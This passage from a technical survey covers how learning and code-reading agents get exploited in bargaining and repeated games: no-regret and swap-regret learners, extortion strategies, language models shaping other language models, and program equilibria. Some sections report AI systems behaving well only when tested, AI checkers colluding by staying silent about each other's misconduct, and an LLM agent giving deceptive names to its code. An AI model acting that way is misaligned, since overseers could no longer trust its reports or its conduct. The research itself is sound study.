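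Publishing the method is therefore riskier for such an agent than publishing the price. A customer who sees only a final price of 99 dollars can accept or refuse it, but one who knows how the agent set that price can work out what to do differently on the next visit. A seller can remove the reward for this kind of lie by committing to the same price for everyone, without using individual reports, but it will then charge some customers less than they would have paid and lose others.

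## Agents that adapt by a known rule

Every price the agent sets in the last example is sensible given what it has observed. The customer's behavior suggests a limit of 62 dollars, for instance, so the agent charges 61. The customer profits from how the agent uses past purchases to set the next price, so an auditor who looked only at today's price would find nothing wrong.

Any agent that learns from its counterparties has this problem, because they supply the experience it learns from. A counterparty who knows the learning rule may even accept losses now to teach the agent a policy that the counterparty can exploit later, as Li and Huang's baiting opponent did in poker. CS-RNR kept the damage small there, but its budget makes sense only in two-player zero-sum games. For buying and selling, researchers have looked for learning rules that nobody can profit from manipulating.

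### Learning with no regret

An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, chosen with hindsight. If $a_t$ is the agent's action in round $t$ and $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have paid in that round, the average regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Bigl[\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)\Bigr].$$

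A learning rule is "no-regret" if this average shrinks to zero (or below) as the game gets longer, whatever the counterparty does.

The best-known example, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. In one version, an action's weight doubles each time that action would have earned a point, so an action that is ten points ahead of another is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a suitable learning speed, the expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.017 points a round.

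The random draws matter here too, because a counterparty who knows a learning rule with no randomness can predict every choice and arrange for that choice to pay nothing while the others pay 1. The agent then earns nothing, although some fixed action would have paid at least half the time.

### A seller who starts by giving the item away

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who knows that the buyer uses no-regret learning. They studied this case because an earlier analysis had found that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with such learning.

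In their main example, scaled here to 600 rounds and prices in dollars, the seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 25 dollars to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 in a quarter and 100 in a quarter. The buyer can bid 0, which gets nothing, or 100, which gets the item at a price the buyer learns only afterwards. For each of the three values, the buyer keeps a running total of what each bid has earned and chooses the bid with the higher total.

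The seller charges nothing for the first 300 rounds and 100 dollars for the last 300.

| Item's value to the buyer | Gain per purchase while free | Gain per purchase at 100 dollars | Buyer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | −75 | after round 400 |
| 50 | 50 | −50 | never |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | never |

In rounds 301 to 400, the buyer pays 100 dollars every time, or 10,000 in total. In the last 200 rounds, it buys about half the time and pays another 10,000. No fixed price would have earned the seller more than 15,000.

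Yet the buyer has no regret. When the item was worth 50 dollars, the buyer's early gains and later losses cancelled out, leaving it with zero, the same as if it had never bought. It overpaid for 300 rounds because the free items kept the total for the high bid above zero.

In this example, the seller can take almost all of the 30,000 dollars the items are worth to the buyer by offering more bids, each cheap at first and expensive later. The same schedule works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller needs to know only that the buyer's learning rule is "mean-based", meaning that it rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. The standard rules multiplicative weights, EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader are all mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several such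 buyers.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth avoids the worst of this, but the seller can still profit from the buyer's learning rule. Suppose a bid of 50 always wins and costs 50, while a bid of 25 costs 25 but wins only after round 200. By then, a buyer that values the item at 100 has gained so much from bidding 50 that it keeps bidding 50 until the end. The seller earns 17,500 dollars.

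Braverman and colleagues also found a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. In the first scheme, the buyer had learned by round 400 not to pay 100 dollars for an item worth 25, but went on paying 100 for items worth 50. It would have finished about 2,500 dollars ahead on those items if it had stopped at the same time. At each value, the modified rule also checks how the buyer would have done by bidding as it does at lower values. No scheme used against this rule earns the seller more per round in the long run than the best fixed price.

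### Swap regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same question for games in general. In its example, the informed player chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the informed player's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
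| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The informed player would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the informed player loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its commitment payoff is therefore 0, which is the most it could get by committing to a policy that the learner then best-responds to.

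Against a mean-based learner, the informed player can do much better. It plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total payoff rises to 50. Then it plays Bottom for 500 rounds. Left now loses a point a round, so after 50 rounds its total is back at zero and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the better reply to Bottom, but its total starts this phase at −500 and catches up only at the end. The informed player collects 2 points in each of 450 rounds, or 0.9 points a round over the whole game.

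The learner finishes with a total of zero. No single column would have earned more, so it has no regret. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 more points by playing Middle. Swap regret counts this kind of loss. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it played that action:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\pi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr],$$

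where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. A no-swap-regret rule keeps this total small compared with the number of rounds. It effectively keeps a separate set of accounts for each action it plays. When such a learner switches to Right, it starts a fresh account in which Middle is immediately ahead, so it soon moves to Middle and the scheme fails.

Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can get more than the commitment payoff per round from a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the informed player chose Top and Bottom with certain frequencies. If the learner has no swap regret, Right was close to a best response to those frequencies, so the informed player did about as well as if it had committed to them. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions, and none of these commitments can give the informed player more than the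 best commitment would.

The informed player can always get close to that payoff against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. It plays its best commitment, slightly adjusted to break ties, in every round until the learner responds to it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out that the informed player can do no better against a no-swap-regret learner, so a counterparty who has read such a learner's rule gains nothing from a more elaborate scheme.

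Ordinary no-regret learning, a weaker rule, is safe in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. But *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for every rule without the swap guarantee, in some game an informed player earns substantially more than its commitment payoff.

In bargaining, however, the commitment payoff can be almost the whole surplus. If a seller with a cost of 60 dollars knows that a buyer's limit is 100 dollars and asks for 99 every day, every no-regret buyer learns to accept. The buyer then gets only 1 dollar of the 40-dollar surplus, even though it has protected itself against manipulation.

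The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. Hartline gives a game in which the informed player has a commitment payoff of zero but can earn up to $r/\epsilon$ a round from a learner with average regret $r$, where $\epsilon$ is the small amount the learner loses by choosing the wrong action. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the informed player earn up to 0.5 a round. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound on average regret for multiplicative weights falls to 0.005 only after about 110,000 rounds.

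### Private values and several learners

A no-swap-regret rule may not be enough to prevent exploitation when players have private information, such as a buyer's secret limit. Hartline notes that these games, and games in which players take turns, require stronger conditions. One such condition is Braverman and colleagues' comparison between different values.

In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) found a simpler remedy for single-item auctions. The bidder represents its strategy as how often it makes each possible bid, for example 0 dollars 50 per cent of the time, 50 dollars 30 per cent and 100 dollars 20 per cent, and it bids higher when its value for the item is higher. After each auction, it calculates how its expected profit would change if it made one bid slightly less often and another slightly more often, and feeds those numbers into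 any no-regret rule.

The proof uses an accounting identity to show that the auctioneer's revenue can exceed that of a truthful auction (one in which bidding one's real value is always best) by at most the learning rules' total regret on these numbers. As the average regret shrinks, so does the extra revenue per round. Multiplicative weights, which could lose almost everything in its ordinary form, is therefore safe when used this way. The result requires all the bidders to use the method, but it holds even if the auctioneer changes the format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

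Learners that are safe individually can be vulnerable as a group. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace where sellers use pricing agents that learn, and the marketplace's owner tries to manipulate those agents. They show that the owner may succeed even if every agent has no swap regret. The agents could act as one learner if they shared secret random draws, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

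Collina and colleagues constructed learning rules that prevent joint manipulation without shared randomness. The agents must compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round, which can be impractically slow. The researchers also proved that no fast method works for all games, unless a widely held assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria is false. The protection also depends on every seller using the prescribed rule.

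### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The schemes described so far change policy partway through. Press and Dyson (2012) found in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a fixed policy can also exploit a learner. Their game has the same payoffs as the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used.

The extortioner remembers only the last round. It chooses an extortion factor, here 3, and cooperates with these probabilities:

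| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0, 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5, 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 |

In a long match, the extortioner's average gain above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does:

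$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1).$$

Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but a quicker argument compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. After mutual cooperation, the chance falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In the other three rows the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. If a player's gain is its payoff minus 1, each change is the extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's, all divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, both gains are 2, and 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. Over a long match the changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The extortioner's average gain must therefore be three times the opponent's.

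An opponent who always defects gets 1 in the long run, and so does the extortioner. An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.91, while the extortioner gets about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Against this cooperative opponent, the extortioner defects in about 36 per cent of rounds.

An opponent that adjusts its policy only to raise its own score will therefore drift toward full cooperation. Whenever its score rises, the extortioner's rises three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that raised their scores in small steps against an extortion factor of 5, and every one ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory doesn't help the opponent, and neither does changing its policy quickly.

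The extortioner can safely publish this policy, because the opponent's best response is to give in. An opponent who understands what is happening may refuse anyway. By defecting, it loses 0.91 points a round, but the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner is watching and can change its policy, it may offer a fairer split. But if it has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only hurts both sides. An agent whose published learning rule follows its own score can't credibly threaten to refuse, because the extortioner knows the agent will eventually give in.

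Experiments with people fit this account. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation pays. People may see little point in punishing a program that won't change its strategy.

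A related policy lets one player set the other's long-run score anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggest using this policy to train an opponent by raising its score whenever its recent moves have a property the first player wants.

### Shaping language models

Opponent shaping means deliberately influencing how another agent learns. Early methods such as LOLA (2018) required access to the opponent's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) reported the first experiments in which one language model shaped another. The shaper had no access to its opponent's weights or learning rule.

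Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner saw the previous round's moves and updated its weights by reinforcement learning after every 20-round game. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after every five games, to maximise its total reward across them. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that made the learner easier to exploit in later games.

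The table gives average points per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but both players do worst if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns the most points, but only if both players do it.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
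|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This prisoner's dilemma had different payoffs from Press and Dyson's, and 3.96 was close to the highest possible score. The learner did much worse than a victim of extortion, who gains something by cooperating. It could have earned 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, held that rate long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cut back further.

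In matching pennies, this learner was far from having no regret. It was losing almost every round by the end of training, whereas a no-regret learner's average loss would have shrunk toward zero because the game is zero-sum.

Shaping can also help the learner. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners settled on the worse outcome in 90 per cent of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to the better one. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation, its opponent's average payoff rose from 1 to 2.86.

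The shaper succeeded against learners that started out more or less cooperative, and a control experiment indicated that its extra information alone didn't explain its success. But all the experiments used one small model, which answered with a single word-piece and could neither send messages nor reason before moving. They suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a language model open to steering, but they don't show how easily a large commercial model could be steered. Counterparties could steer such a model this way only if its developer trained it on its dealings with them. The agents that Piche and colleagues tested against new attackers had stopped learning, so attackers couldn't shape them through further training but could still search their fixed policy for weaknesses.

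Another approach is to search for a learning rule that performs well against shapers. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as the learning rule for a second, smaller network that plays the game. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience. During training, the researchers repeatedly froze the rule, trained an exploiter against it, and added the exploiter to its future opponents. The exploiter could read the agent's current policy after each update and choose its own policy in reply, so the rule was trained under close to full disclosure. In a tournament of small games against established shaping methods, some of which could see their opponents' policies or parameters, the rule had the highest average score. This training prepares the rule for the exploiters the researchers found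 in six rounds of search, whereas a no-swap-regret rule has a proven limit against every opponent.

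## Agents that read each other's source code

Players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma can't punish a defector in the next round, as they can in the repeated game. With Press and Dyson's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1.

Programs that can read each other may do better. Suppose each owner submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. If one owner replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, the other program reads different code and may choose a different move. In a program equilibrium, neither owner can gain by submitting a different program.

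### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls it CliqueBot. If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, but an owner who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. CliqueBot is also safe to publish, because it cooperates only with a program certain to cooperate in return.

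Its weakness is that it ignores what the other program does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. Two companies that write their agents independently will almost never produce the same text, so they would have to agree on the exact program in advance.

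### Cooperating only after a proof

A program can instead judge the other by its behaviour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical proofs for this. A later version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs up to some length $k$ for one showing that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

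Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* why nobody can exploit DupocBot. They assume that its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so in that case the other program does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never gets 0, however well the other owner knows its code. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects and gets 1.

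The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This requirement seems circular, as if neither proof could start, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the problem. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

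1. If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 from DupocBot's code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Both copies find this proof and cooperate.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, "If L is provable, then P is true." If the system could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable, and from these two it could prove P. By step 2, P would then be true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

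DupocBot searches only proofs up to length $k$, so the proof of cooperation requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two copies cooperate whenever $k$ is above some threshold, but they don't calculate the threshold.

The same kind of loop can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two copies of it defect against each other and get 1 each, even though this rule sounds more trusting. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

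When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by proving this. They noticed that each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the programs' searches for proofs either both succeed or both fail. In each case, one program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so CupodBot must be the one that cooperates.

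Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months.

The project also corrected a published example. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In fact, it defects against every opponent once its proof search is long enough. A proof that it defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, which makes the conditional true whatever the opponent does, so this proof, too, would cause the program to defect.

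### Running the other program

Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A program can still run the network and see what it does. The obvious plan is to run the other program against one's own code and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

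With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a program playing against its copy starts a chain of nested runs, and each run has a 5 per cent chance of being the last. The chain averages 19 simulations and reaches 100 about 0.6 per cent of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both real programs therefore cooperate every time, and each gets a payoff of 3.

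Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and defects otherwise. The average payoffs are

$$\text{program: } 0.05\cdot0+0.95\cdot1=0.95,$$

$$\text{defector: } 0.05\cdot5+0.95\cdot1=1.20.$$

The defector would have earned 3 by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates only some of the time also averages less than 3, so two copies of the program form a program equilibrium. The program is slightly less safe than DupocBot, but an opponent who knows its code can push its average at most 0.05 below the 1 point the program could guarantee by always defecting. These results assume that the other program can't detect whether it is being simulated.

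According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate their counterparties can cooperate with programs that search for proofs, so owners don't all have to choose the same method.

With a third player, each program has two others to run. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of simulation levels in advance. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

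### Equilibria that favour one side

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem" for program games, named after a similar result about repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the other players can hold it to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

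The theorem allows mutual cooperation, but also much worse outcomes. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither owner can change the other program's move by submitting a different program.

An equilibrium can also be very unequal. Suppose Ann and Ben submit the same program, which defects unless the other program is an exact copy. Against a copy, it always cooperates when playing for Ann but only 40 per cent of the time when playing for Ben. Ann averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points and Ben averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Ann can't do better by changing her program, because Ben's would then defect and she would get at most 1.

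Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) found the same problem in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, where both agents watch a joint simulation before they move. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level there is a chance of, say, 1 per cent that the device refuses to start another simulation. An agent that defects is probably in a simulation, where the agents watching can see the defection and punish it.

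Reading each other's source code makes cooperation possible, but it also lets one agent extort the other. One agent could threaten to defect unless the other accepts a payoff of 0 whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to simulate the other, the number would be divisible by ten in about one encounter in ten.

In the rice sale, either side can hold the other to a gain of zero by refusing to trade, so programs can sustain any price from 1 to 2 dollars. The owners still have to settle on a price, and each will want to submit a program that favours its own side. If the seller's program trades only at 1.90 dollars and the buyer's only at 1.10, there is no sale, just as when two people make incompatible commitments.

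### Unequal computing power

An agent with little computing power can search only short proofs. DupocBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof, so a limited search makes it miss some chances to cooperate. CupodBot cooperates when its search fails, even though the other program may be about to defect, so a better-equipped opponent could exploit it by writing code that is hard to analyse. The weaker side is therefore safer with a program that defects when its search fails.

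Even two programs with the same limit may fail to cooperate, since proving that a search fails can take longer than the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. This program cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that the other program's search fails. Whether such a short proof exists is an open question in logic. The paper's largest set has twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. The outcomes for 9 of those pairs depend on questions of this kind.

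PrudentBot is a stricter version of DupocBot that cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against programs that always defect. It therefore scores 5 points against a program that always cooperates, while DupocBot scores 3. But whether two copies of PrudentBot cooperate depends on the same open question.

Simulation makes demands of its own. An agent that runs on a phone can't simulate a counterparty that needs a data centre.

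### Code that the other side cannot verify

So far, each program has read the code that its opponent actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues drop this assumption. They suppose that both players can secretly replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move they like. They prove that, when neither player randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without code.

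In the prisoner's dilemma, if both programs cooperate, one owner can substitute a lookalike that defects. The other program doesn't detect the substitution and still cooperates, so the cheating owner gets 5 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

Testing a program doesn't necessarily solve this, since a program that can tell tests from real encounters may behave well only in the tests. Duclaux and colleagues connect this risk to AI models that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

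### Partial transparency

Most agents will know something about each other's programs, perhaps only which company made the other's model, but will not be able to read them in full. In the partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It works out how it would respond to each one, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold.

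A program with a caution level of 0.8, for example, cooperates if it is 85 per cent sure that it faces a program it would cooperate with, but defects if it is only 70 per cent sure. This rule weakens DupocBot's guarantee, because the actual opponent may be one of the unlikely defectors on the list.

The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes:

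$$t=1-\frac{H(B\mid S)}{\log_2 N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible programs and $H(B\mid S)$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. Narrowing them down to four leaves 2 bits, so the transparency is one third.

The experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 2, and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got −1. The researchers calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

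With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside programs that cooperate more readily. If a third of the population is DupocBot and the rest always cooperate, a constant defector averages ⅔ × 3 = 2, the same as everyone else. If DupocBot were any rarer, the defector would average more than the others.

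Under partial transparency, more cautious programs needed more information before cooperating. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The programs had difficulty distinguishing opponents that behaved alike in one set of experiments, and opponents whose code looked alike in the other.

| Caution level | Threshold, information about behaviour | Threshold, information about code |
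|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

These sharp thresholds depend on assuming one answer to the open question in logic, which affects two pairs of the eight programs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but so do some ranges of low transparency. The programs are also far simpler than any real negotiating agent.

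Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a model closer to neural networks. Each agent has a number that it adjusts to raise its own payoff, and its probability of cooperating depends on that number plus $\gamma$ times the other agent's. So $\gamma$ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's internals. If both agents start by cooperating half the time, learning moves them toward cooperation when $\gamma$ is above a threshold. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 3/7, or about 0.43. But when the agents also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response at all, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

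### Cooperation at someone else's expense

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is good for the two players, but it may harm other people. For example, if two sellers' pricing agents can read each other's code, they may be able to keep prices high for their customers. Each agent would undercut the other only if the other's code showed that it would do the same.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that developers assign to check one another's work. Each system might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both might prefer that neither reports. Cooperating then means staying silent, and the greater transparency that produced cooperation in the experiments would help the systems collude against the people relying on their reports.

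### Language models that write the programs

A language model can read an opponent's program and write its own in response. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

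OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, judged 87.6 per cent of programs correctly. It still scored 84.2 per cent after the researchers removed the comments and replaced nearly all the meaningful names with random text, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a sound proof search never mistakes a defector for a cooperator.

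The researchers also tested whether language models could write a less brittle version of CliqueBot. Without coordinating beforehand, two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This doesn't show that they recognised similar code. The instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round.

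In the main experiment, agents based on another Chinese model, Kimi K2, wrote programs for ten successive matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before each match, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. During play, each program could also read the other's current code. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to mislead the opponent when this would help. They ran each pairing ten times.

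They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

The other agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents despite their instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate populations in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

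The programs used the opponent's current code most in the first match. After that, they relied more on the opponent's moves, and the agents adapted by rewriting their programs between matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, as the agents found that variants of tit-for-tat worked well. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which doesn't require access to code.

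Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently developed a method in which a language model reads an opponent's code, writes code in response, and improves it using scores and error reports. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Because players' interests largely align in such games, these results provide little evidence about exploitation.

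One deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows how published code can mislead a reader without being false. It had worked out that its opponent always chased coins by a simple, predictable rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the move with the best result, while making its program look like another simple coin-chaser. The disguise would include a decoy function and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

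The finished program contained neither, but it reused the opponent's routines and gave the simulation harmless-sounding names such as "score_after". A counterparty that traced the program's steps could still find the simulation, but one that skimmed the code for familiar names could easily miss it.

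## Designs for bargaining under full disclosure

A disguise like the coin-chaser's fails against a counterparty that reads carefully. Kerckhoffs's principle is a safer starting point. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A bargaining agent should likewise resist exploitation even if the counterparty knows everything except the private data and random draws that the design keeps secret.

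A cipher key makes a good secret because it is random, the user can replace it after a leak, and the encrypted messages don't reveal it. A rock-paper-scissors player's random draws have the same properties. A price limit has none of them, because it depends on the owner's finances, the owner can't replace it after a leak, and offers based on it tend to reveal it. Rani's noisy concessions used random draws to hide the limit, but each further offer revealed more about it.

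### A price that cannot move

One solution is to bargain in a way that makes the limit useless to the counterparty. Suppose a seller has a cost of 0.2, and the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller posts a price $p$, which the buyer can only take or leave. The buyer takes it with probability $1-p$, so the seller's average gain is

$$(p-0.2)(1-p).$$

This is largest at a price of 0.6, where the seller earns 0.16.

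For any cost $c$, the best price is $(1+c)/2$, so a buyer who knows the rule can work out from a price of 0.6 that the cost is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The buyer gains nothing from this because the seller's agent cannot accept less than 0.6, even though the seller would profit from an offer of 0.25. The design therefore passes the test without relying on secrecy.

This design misses some worthwhile trades. Buyers who would pay between 0.2 and 0.6 leave without the item, although it is worth more to them than it costs the seller. If all worthwhile trades took place, the two sides would share an average surplus of 0.32. At a price of 0.6, the seller gets 0.16 on average and the buyer gets 0.08. The remaining 0.08, a quarter of the attainable surplus, is lost.

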